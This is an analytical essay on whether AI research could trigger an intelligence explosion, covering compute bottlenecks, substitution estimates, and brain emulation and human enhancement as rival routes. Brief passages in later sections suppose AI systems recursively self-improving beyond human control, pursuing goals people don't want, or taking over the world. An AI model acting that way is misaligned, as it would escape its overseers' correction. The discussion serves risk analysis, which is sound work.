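AI research needs labour, from people or software, and computing power ("compute") for experiments. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for the resulting research effort is

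*F* = [*γK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>*γ*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>. The table shows how much research effort grows if the weights are equal, labour increases and compute stays the same.

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
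|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

A thousandfold increase in research labour is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands. If *σ* is 0.5, the extra labour would only double the research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

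The formula treats both inputs alike, which gives absurd results at the extremes. With *σ* at 0.5, a company whose researchers shared a single abacus could at most double its research effort by acquiring unlimited chips. So *σ* can't be that low over the whole range, though it might be that low near present input levels.

### What four AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of *σ* for leading AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

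Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and *σ* determines how much more:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

Here *H* is the number of employees, *w* is their average wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means that each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the companies used about six times as much compute per employee. This suggests that compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other.

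The second version of their model counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may have to test it at close to the size of the company's biggest model. The number of such tests a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its biggest models, multiplied by a factor *x* for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. With this change, the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

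The estimates reach opposite conclusions because computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. If companies spent a growing share on computation as its price fell relative to wages, they must have been using it in place of staff. But the biggest models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. That companies still spent a growing share on experiments suggests they couldn't do without them.

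The data are rough. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, which puts experiments at 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs at 10 per cent. The two sources may define experiments differently. An error of the same factor every year would not change *σ*, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, the assumption could badly distort the estimate, especially in the second version.

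Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | *σ* using raw compute | *σ* using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

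They describe the results of these checks as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The evidence for substitution is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

If compute and labour are substitutes, growth accelerates whenever *λ* exceeds *β* in the growth equation, just as it would without a compute bottleneck. If they are complements, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

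A rising *x* may offer a way round the bottleneck. A fixed *x* makes no difference to these conditions, but *x* would keep rising if researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally able, so their estimates can't show how much more a cleverer researcher would achieve with the same chips. If experiments are the scarce input, one mind that chooses them well, whether a new AI or an enhanced person, may be worth more than a million fast copies of a mediocre one.

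### Research on a fixed supply of chips

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate relies on unreliable data. According to an automatic summary of their article, they also considered the middle case, in which *σ* is 1. With a weight of about two thirds on compute, returns to research fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which is below the level needed for acceleration. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much difference compute makes. Cunningham and colleagues, who also find the existing estimates inconclusive, suggest the cheaper option of surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

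By one well-known estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute, and together the changes they tested made training less than ten times more efficient.

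The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to 77 times less at the scale of leading models in 2017. They estimate that the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help more as training runs grow, so a laboratory that had never expanded its computers would have gained far less from the same discoveries. However, the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation.

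Cunningham and colleagues (2026) agree that past progress favoured large training runs, but say researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small computers, as some academic laboratories already do. An intelligence explosion remains possible under this explanation, but nobody has tested how much such a search could achieve.

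Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, to show that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But Gundlach and colleagues note that the 2020 study's rule for dividing compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong for larger models, partly because the researchers had worked with such small ones. The 2022 study corrected the rule.

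OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company short of chips would probably only do this if it valued the agents' work more than other uses of the chips. But the share probably started very small, and the first agents may have been much more useful than the next thousand would be. Tadepalli's simulations crossed the threshold for an explosion about half the time, but he leaves shortages of experimental and training compute to future research, so his result doesn't show whether they would prevent an explosion either.

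Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can generate practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments. Forethought replies that part of software progress is learning the same abilities from less data, and that an AI could design a more efficient learning method inside a data centre and then apply it elsewhere.

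### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improving machines would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this claim so extraordinary that it needs very strong evidence, and warns against extrapolating growth curves. For example, a 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

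Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the easiest fish first, which leaves the ones that are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new medicines approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

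Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

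Much of this also applies to emulated brains and enhanced humans. Thorstad accepts that engineers could improve the first brain emulation quickly, for instance by simplifying its neurons, but expects the easy improvements to run out. Geneticists and implant designers would face the same problem.

Defenders of a software-driven explosion reply that the exponent *β* already accounts for new ideas getting harder to find, and that growth still accelerates if *λ*/*β* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this ratio for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the plausible range extends well below 1.

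They calculate from the averages of these estimates that AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. The average for *λ* is 1.40, although Jones's model limits it to 1. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the same acceleration would take nearly two years. Both calculations leave out compute and data.

Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies kept spending more. Thorstad sees this as an unsustainable effort to offset diminishing returns. A defender of recursive growth could answer that, as AI improved, it would supply the extra researchers itself. But it would not supply the extra factories and laboratories in the same way, so this answer works only if labour can substitute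 for equipment.

Thorstad also challenged defenders to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR has since provided a candidate, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months from 2024. AI's performance on these tasks can overstate its usefulness in real work, but the growth is clearly not linear.

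Cunningham and colleagues describe more recent evidence for Thorstad's view, a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The result comes from a single run published in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

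Thorstad's argument is stronger against growth that continues until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice than against a shorter burst. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe would take about nine doublings of software efficiency, or a 512-fold gain, far less than the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023. They accept that returns must eventually fall below the threshold, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

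### Capability and its effects on society

A system can become far more capable without changing much outside the company that built it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. They also think AI's progress could accelerate on a narrow set of tasks, such as improving algorithms, while its broader usefulness grew more slowly.

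Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of social change will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative. A year earlier, two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them happen at different speeds, and that the largest economic and social effects would take decades.

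Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. An AI might find promising drugs very quickly, but each one would still need clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Many sceptics end their argument there. Kapoor and colleagues treat institutions as a constraint that people can change, and ask whether regulators could work differently and whether computer simulations could replace some tests.

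This argument is mainly about AI's effects, and slow effects don't necessarily slow the loop. An AI company can put a new model to work on the next one immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Institutions still affect the loop through money and electricity. Companies need revenue or investors to pay for chips, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Biological enhancement involves doctors, regulators and parents in every cycle, so the same institutions that delay AI's effects would delay enhancement itself.

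Slow adoption doesn't protect people from every effect either. Chan and colleagues give the example of a designed virus, which spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. AI could speed up the design of both, but the vaccine would still have to pass through slower institutions.

### Which delays more intelligence could shorten

The causes of delay differ between routes. For emulation and enhancement, the table uses the delays described earlier. The last two columns are judgements about what a more capable researcher could change.

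| Route | What each cycle waits for | What more intelligence could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained AI | Training runs, chips and electricity | Training, and the number of experiments | Building factories and power stations |
| Emulation | Neurons growing in dishes, tissue processing and scanning | Tracing neurons and choosing what to measure | Cells maturing and chemicals soaking into tissue |
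| Biological enhancement | Laboratory work, trials and childhood | Laboratory work and parts of the trials | Most of the 20 to 25 years before a child can do research |
| Brain implants | Surgery, trials and practice | Design and decoding software | Healing, and waiting for side effects |
| Tools and organisations | People learning and reorganising | The design of the tools | The speed at which people learn |

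Trained AI has the most room to shorten its delays. A training run can take three months or more, but a company can also improve a finished model repeatedly without starting again, or find a method that reaches the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Making chips and building data centres takes years because of engineering, money and permits, though robots might eventually speed up much of the work. Meanwhile, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Even if extra labour adds little without more chips, AI research could keep growing with the chip supply, provided that the size of the experiments it needs doesn't grow just as fast.

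Most of the biological delays in brain emulation come before the first copy runs. More money would buy more microscopes and dishes, and a cleverer scientist might need fewer batches of neurons, but each batch would still need time to mature. Once an emulation exists, the main constraint is the supply of chips. A shortage would limit emulations more than it would limit trained AI, because the first emulations might need about 20,000 chips each.

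Clinical trials can be shortened somewhat if regulators read applications faster and more hospitals recruit volunteers at once. But researchers can't detect a side effect that takes five years to appear any sooner unless they find an early sign that predicts it. Such a sign is hard to find for embryo selection, because today's genetic scores explain very little of the variation in infants' abilities. Computer simulation won't help much until somebody can model how a brain develops, which is also an unsolved problem in emulation.

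Iterated embryo selection would avoid only part of this delay, because the children would still have to grow up. Better science or faster approval would do little to shorten that wait.

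## Whether growth would move to the fastest-improving substrate

Children grow up slowly, but nobody who wants more intelligence has to wait for them. An investor can buy shares in an AI company and a geneticist can retrain as a programmer. The enhanced children can also go into AI research once they are adults. Several writers therefore expect growth in intelligence to end up in whichever substrate improves fastest, wherever it began. Their argument needs five premises:

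1. More than one substrate can support minds that help to improve intelligence.
2. One substrate improves much faster than the others and doesn't soon reach a ceiling.
3. Money, knowledge or minds can pass from the slower substrates to the faster one.
4. The faster substrate doesn't go on needing something that only a slower one can supply.
5. Nobody stops the move.

If all five are true, most of the growth will eventually happen in the faster substrate. People could still get smarter, for example by 10 IQ points a generation, while machines far surpassed them.

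If biologists learned to improve brains faster than developers improve AI, the premises imply that growth should move towards brains. Most writers expect the opposite. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that machines can ultimately process far more information than a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced. Chalmers expected enhanced brains to fall behind because neurons are slow and the brain's basic design may limit how well it can think.

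### Effort, help and minds

Growth could move in three ways, which don't have to happen together.

Money and researchers can move to where returns are highest without anyone planning it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cited the slow progress of climate talks as a sign of how hard it is for politicians to resist market forces. He expected preventing AI research to be similarly difficult, and stopping people from building faster computers to be harder still.

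Progress on one route to greater intelligence can speed up another. Bostrom thought human enhancement would "hasten the day when machines overtake us" because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. Chalmers similarly thought that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large groups, might build a more intelligent AI much sooner than ordinary people could.

Intelligence gained through one route could also be used to improve that same route. Yudkowsky (2007) guessed that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to "design the next generation of brain-computer interfaces". They might, but an engineer with such an implant could work on AI instead, and would have good reason to if a year's work there produced a larger gain in intelligence.

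Human minds could move to a faster-improving substrate if people became software. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of other systems. Engineers might scan a whole brain, run the scan on a computer and then improve it. Or tiny devices might replace the neurons one at a time, each after learning to imitate the neuron it replaces.

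Hutter described a more gradual change in a brain joined to a computer. The combination might explode in intelligence, but "what would explode is the increasingly dominant artificial part", and the brain would eventually become superfluous. Asking which part is improving is a better test of whether growth has moved than asking what the system is made of. Chalmers counted people with brain implants as artificial, so under his definition any improvement in a patient with an implant would count as growth moving to machines.

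### If machines still need people

Suppose that people do 99 per cent of the research on intelligence at first and machines do 1 per cent. Human effort, *H*, grows by 1 per cent a year, while machine effort, *M*, doubles every year. After *t* years,

*H* = 0.99 × 1.01<sup>*t*</sup> and *M* = 0.01 × 2<sup>*t*</sup>

Machines do as much as people when (2/1.01)<sup>*t*</sup> = 99, which happens after about 6.7 years.

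If the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, total output is *H* + *M*. After five years, output has risen by only 36 per cent and people still do about three quarters of the work. After ten years, output is 11 times its starting level and machines do 90 per cent of the work.

Suppose instead that human and machine work are strict complements, and that every 99 hours of human work need exactly one hour of machine work. Extra machine hours are then useless, and output grows by 1 per cent a year from the beginning. If equal amounts of each were needed, machine work would be scarce at first, so output would double every year until machine work matched human work. After that, output would grow by 1 per cent a year.

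Real research probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose machines can do all of the work except a fixed share, *q*, that requires people. Output is then the smaller of *H* + *M* and *H*/*q*. The table shows output relative to its starting level.

| Years | People needed for none of the work | For 1% | For 10% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 1.10 |
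| 15 | 329 | 115 | 11.5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 10,487 | 121 | 12.1 | 1.22 |

Even if people have to do only a hundredth of the work, growth falls to 1 per cent a year after about 13 and a half years, though by then output has risen more than a hundredfold. The limit also rises if machines learn to do more of that work. If the share people must do halved every year, output could keep doubling.

Complementarity between people and machines also changes which investments have the highest returns. Once people are the scarce input, buying more machines adds nothing to output, but making researchers 10 per cent more productive raises it by 10 per cent. Investors seeking the highest returns would then spend more on training or enhancing people, so effort can move back to the substrate that improves more slowly.

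Whether growth would move therefore depends heavily on whether people remain necessary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, but sceptics doubt that AI will substitute for them. In chess, people went from being useful partners for computers to being no use in about 12 years. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities, but the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish unaided doubled in seven months. This suggests that the share of work that needs people is falling, but nobody knows whether it will reach zero.

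### Where the money goes

Effort is the easiest of the three to measure. djbinder, whose memo estimated the cost of emulating a human brain, puts world spending on AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year. Spending on brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, several thousand times less. According to Schons, only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on it. Spending on biological enhancement is harder to add up, because fertility clinics and stem-cell laboratories do much of the relevant work for other reasons.

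The funding gap between AI and brain emulation fits the claim that effort goes to the fastest-improving substrate, but it doesn't show that effort has moved. Emulation never had much funding to lose, and AI companies attract investors partly because they already have products to sell, while an emulation company would have none for years.

Some investment in brain research is meant mainly to improve AI. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a summary of a Wired report, describes Flourish, a startup with $500 million, enough to fund emulation research at its present rate for more than a decade. But Flourish wants to find the principles behind the brain's abilities and use them to build AI that learns continuously and needs far less power.

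Some investment also goes to biological substrates. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which hopes to connect brains to computers. Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026) describes The Biological Computing Co., whose founders want living neurons to compete with silicon chips, partly because brains use much less energy. That investment is small, and because the company would use neurons as computer hardware, its success wouldn't make people more intelligent.

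### Partial brain emulations

Flourish's plan resembles something Bostrom predicted in The Conversation. He expected emulation to produce a cruder, distorted version of a human mind before anyone could copy a particular person's. Even before that, the work would probably spill over into "neuromorphic AI", which uses only some of the brain's methods. Programmers already know that the brain is a neural network, learns from rewards and is organised in layers. A few more principles might be enough to build such AI, and finding them could be much easier than copying a whole brain.

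Benson-Tilsen argued this more fully in 2026. A partial brain emulation is software that reproduces some of the brain's useful mechanisms without reproducing a whole person. It doesn't need to talk or think. An accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days would count.

He argues that scientists can't go directly from today's knowledge to a whole emulation, because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. For example, they understand the brain's electrical signals much better than the slower changes behind learning. For years, they would be able to reproduce some mechanisms and not others. An AI company could use each mechanism as soon as it was ready, while an emulation team would have to wait for the missing ones.

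Researchers might try to fill the gaps with machine learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make matters worse, because finding some mechanism that works is easier than finding the one people have. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. AI developers would also learn from it how to combine parts of a brain with their own methods.

He considers two ways to avoid this and doubts both. A single secret project might complete the whole emulation before anyone else could use the parts, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years. A team might instead copy a brain without trying to understand it, but tools that could copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex sooner, and other people could use those tools.

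Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic in 2023, arguing that connectomics looked promising for reducing the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen partly accepts this, because mapping the brain's connections doesn't require working out how it learns. The learning rules are probably worth more to an AI company than the map, but a project that avoided studying them would produce only an emulation that couldn't learn.

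So far there is little sign of large spillovers from neuroscience to AI. djbinder sorted 20 major advances in AI by how strongly they were connected to neuroscience. Two had a strong connection: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. Five had a weak connection, and the other 13, including the transformer, had none. Using these counts and spending figures, djbinder estimates that $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

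Benson-Tilsen replies that AI has borrowed little because neuroscience hasn't got very far. Both views predict small spillovers so far, so the record can't settle this. They differ on whether AI still lacks something important that is easiest to find in a brain. djbinder also tried assuming a 20 per cent chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that saves AI developers five years. That would save an average of one year per decade, a far larger effect, but djbinder considers the assumption generous. If AI keeps improving quickly without such a discovery, borrowing from the brain will matter less.

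### What AI does for brain science

AI, in turn, already helps researchers map brains. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) credits neural networks with greatly reducing the work of tracing neurons by hand, the most laborious part of early connectomics. AI isn't the only reason for faster progress. The paper also shows the value of automating image collection, using the example of eight worm connectomes that researchers had completed by 2021 at about 40 times the speed of the first.

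The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has also fallen sharply. In 2023, a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that correcting the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough, though nobody has completed a mouse connectome at that price. AI accounts for only part of the fall, because Google's tracing software is one of three advances behind it, along with expansion microscopy and colour-coding proteins.

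Human brains are still far beyond these methods. Google's system lets a person check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly nine million people. Better software could reduce this labour enormously, since AI may eventually do the checking alone.

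Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Lichtman, a Harvard biologist, expect AI to do much more than trace neurons. It might also provide other information that emulation needs. It might estimate the strength of each connection by combining a map of the tissue with recordings from a few of its neurons, and identify cell types, or the molecules inside cells, from images that don't show them directly.

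AI's contribution to research on the genetics of intelligence is less clear. AI might help identify which genetic variants affect the brain, but researchers would still need DNA and test results from very large numbers of people.

AI could therefore speed up every slower route, but that wouldn't necessarily keep growth in brains. If neuroscience speeds up mainly because its software keeps improving, then improvements in machines already determine the pace, even though people benefit. Enhanced people could also help advance AI, but children selected as embryos today wouldn't reach AI research until the early 2050s, while AI is already helping to map brains.

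### Why minds might stay behind

Moving minds to another substrate would be much harder than moving money. djbinder's memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips for AI by the end of 2026. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, all of these chips together could run 2,000 emulated people.

The owners of the chips needed for one emulated person could instead use them to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A company that wanted faster research would choose the AI unless the emulated person were worth more than all of those copies. So growth could move to computers decades before many human minds are emulated.

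Ownership is another obstacle to moving. Unlike a biological person, an emulated person would depend on whoever owned the hardware they ran on. It is also unclear what the emulation would own. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed, resulting in two people, BioDave and DigiDave. He thinks it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions and that DigiDave is a copy, in which case Dave has not moved to the new hardware.

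Today's methods of mapping brains cut the brain into slices, so the biological original would not survive. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious. He leans towards thinking it would also be the same person, but he isn't sure, and he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to make one. Many people would presumably refuse the procedure.

People's wish to stay biological may affect who takes part in the growth, but it would do little to keep that growth in biological brains. In Hanson's emulation economy, copies of a few hundred people do most of the work, so a few volunteers could be enough, and trained AI needs none.

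The philosopher David Pearce thinks biological minds could keep growing in intelligence by themselves. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes future "biohackers" who edit their own genes, use the gain in intelligence to make better edits, and grow new neurons from stem cells. They might also enlarge their skulls to hold bigger brains. This would be a recursive loop, and adults would not have to wait for another generation to benefit. But nobody can yet make an adult more intelligent by editing genes, and the loop would also have to keep pace with AI. Pearce expects the biohackers to use computers to design their genes, so part of the loop would run on chips from the start.

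### Laws and agreed delays

Chalmers thought it entirely possible that people would use laws, money or even military force to stop AI from surpassing them, though he doubted they could do so forever. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to stop it, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to develop such AI first. This was one conversation, but the same reasoning could apply to rival companies.

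A ban would have to cover nearly everyone. Chalmers suggests that a single AI that strongly wanted to create more capable successors might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion if it were the first of its kind. If other advanced AIs already existed, they might be able to control it. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that a lack of willingness is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, but he doesn't consider such unwillingness very likely.

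Laws could also push growth towards machines. A country that banned embryo selection but did not restrict AI would block a slow route to greater intelligence while leaving a faster one open. Using laws to push growth away from machines would be harder. djbinder thinks developing superintelligence from an emulated person would probably require a worldwide moratorium on improving other AI, because trained AI would be cheaper and easier to improve.

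Cortese proposes a delay instead of a ban. After each round of self-improvement, an AI would have to wait until people had raised their own intelligence before starting the next. It would treat their enhancement as a necessary part of its own improvement, so that people and machines stayed roughly equal.

Waiting would greatly slow an AI's growth. An AI that gains 10 per cent every six months is 2.6 times as capable after five years. If people took five years to complete each upgrade, an AI that waited for them would have gained only 10 per cent in that time. A developer who ignored the rule would soon have a large lead, and building the rule into one AI's goals would not restrain any other AI. The proposal could keep growth from moving to the fastest-improving substrate only if every serious developer adopted it and could check that the others had.

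### Buying improvements instead of making them

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who has written about models of AI growth, raises a different objection to the argument, often made, that a self-improving AI will pull away from everyone else because each gain helps it make the next. He points out that this requires self-improvement to be the AI's fastest way to advance, not just a fast one. If it could advance faster by earning money and buying what it needs, its growth would depend on the rest of the economy.

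His model has two inputs. An AI can buy hardware, *H*, but has to write its own software, *S*. Its intelligence is

*I* = *H*<sup>*a*</sup>*S*<sup>*b*</sup>

where *a* and *b* show how much each input matters. The AI spends part of its effort improving its software and the rest earning money for hardware. To become as intelligent as possible, it should devote a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) to software. If the two inputs matter equally, it should spend half its time working for other people. Hoffman finds that the best split stays the same even if hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work becomes better paid.

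The model can still produce explosive growth if *a* + *b* is more than 1. But the AI needs customers to pay it and factories to make its chips. If those factories can't expand quickly, hardware becomes more expensive and growth slows, however good the AI is at programming.

Learning from rivals would also reduce any one AI's lead. If developers shared or licensed their algorithms, a competitor could buy the latest hardware, add the latest software and catch up almost at once, but secrecy could let the leading project extend its lead. Hoffman's objection is therefore strongest against the idea of a single AI leaving everyone else behind.

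This argument is weaker against the claim that growth moves to machines. The AI in his model spends its earnings on more computer hardware, and the rivals who copy its algorithms also run them on computers. Trade may even speed up the move. A company that wants more intelligence can buy access to an AI today, but no one knows how to raise the intelligence of its staff, and doing so would take years even with a known method. People could stay in business as customers, suppliers and owners long after most of the improvement had moved to machines.

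## Whether people should choose a slower route

Even if people kept trading with the machines as customers and owners, they might not stay in control of them. Many supporters of human enhancement and brain emulation accept that AI is improving faster than brains can, but favour a slower route because they expect it to be safer. Some want governments to hold AI back until that route can work.

Benson-Tilsen writes in an *FAQ* that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years. He pursues it anyway because he thinks nobody alive today can make such an AI safe.

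### Starting with human values

AI developers can't tell from a network's weights what it will try to do. An enhanced person would presumably have ordinary human motives, which other people have a lifetime of practice at judging. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls people "pre-aligned" for this reason, where alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people want. The hope is that people one or two steps beyond Einstein could recognise their own blind spots and work out how to build a safe superintelligence at the first attempt.

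This hope depends partly on telling kind people from ruthless ones. Employers can do that imperfectly with adults, but nobody can do it with embryos, and a genetic score for intelligence doesn't measure kindness. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because choosing who deserved it would be unworkable and ethically fraught. Some enhanced people would then be ruthless, as some people are now.

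Safety would depend on the majority being able to stop the few people who do harm. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that a technology open to everyone helps the majority do this, while a technology open only to a few helps those with access escape restraint. Unequal access would therefore be dangerous as well as unfair. He roughly estimated that one strong method would cost $100,000, which most of the world's families couldn't pay.

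Emulation makes the problem of power worse because whoever controls an emulation can run many copies of it, whereas an enhanced scientist lives one life at ordinary speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that people are often not very nice, so a human mind may be a poor template for something so powerful.

An altered emulation might also lose human values. In a 2024 essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen judged this danger much greater for emulation than for other kinds of enhancement. Structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people value, and they vary more than the cortex does, so they would be harder to model. One commenter thought enhanced people posed the same problem, because nobody knows how to raise intelligence greatly while preserving what someone cares about. This is less worrying for modest genetic gains, which combine variants people already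 carry, but there is no experience with people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence.

Genetic enhancement gives people time to react. If the first selected children had serious problems, parents could stop using the method before the next generation. Emulation might take decades to arrive but then change the world very quickly, since in Hanson's scenario the emulation economy doubles every month or so.

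| Route | Where its values would come from | How fast it could change | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Training that nobody can fully check | Months per cycle | It pursues something people don't want |
| AI that borrows some of the brain's methods | Training, perhaps with fragments of human motivation | Perhaps as fast | The same, in a system that is harder to understand |
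| Faithful emulation | A particular person | Slow to arrive, then possibly very fast | Concentrated power, and values that drift after alterations |
| Enhanced people | Human nature and upbringing | 25 to 30 years per cycle | Unequal access, and faster AI research |

### What smarter people would do about AI

Bostrom expected enhanced people to bring about machine superintelligence sooner but handle its arrival better. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement might also make people less eager to build it. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less to gain from taking the risk of building AI. Cleverer AI researchers might see the danger and refuse to continue.

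He thinks extra intelligence would help people make AI safe more than it would help them build it recklessly. Developers can fail to build a powerful AI many times and learn from each failure, but they may get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. With only one chance, they would have to rely on foresight, which takes more intelligence than trial and error.

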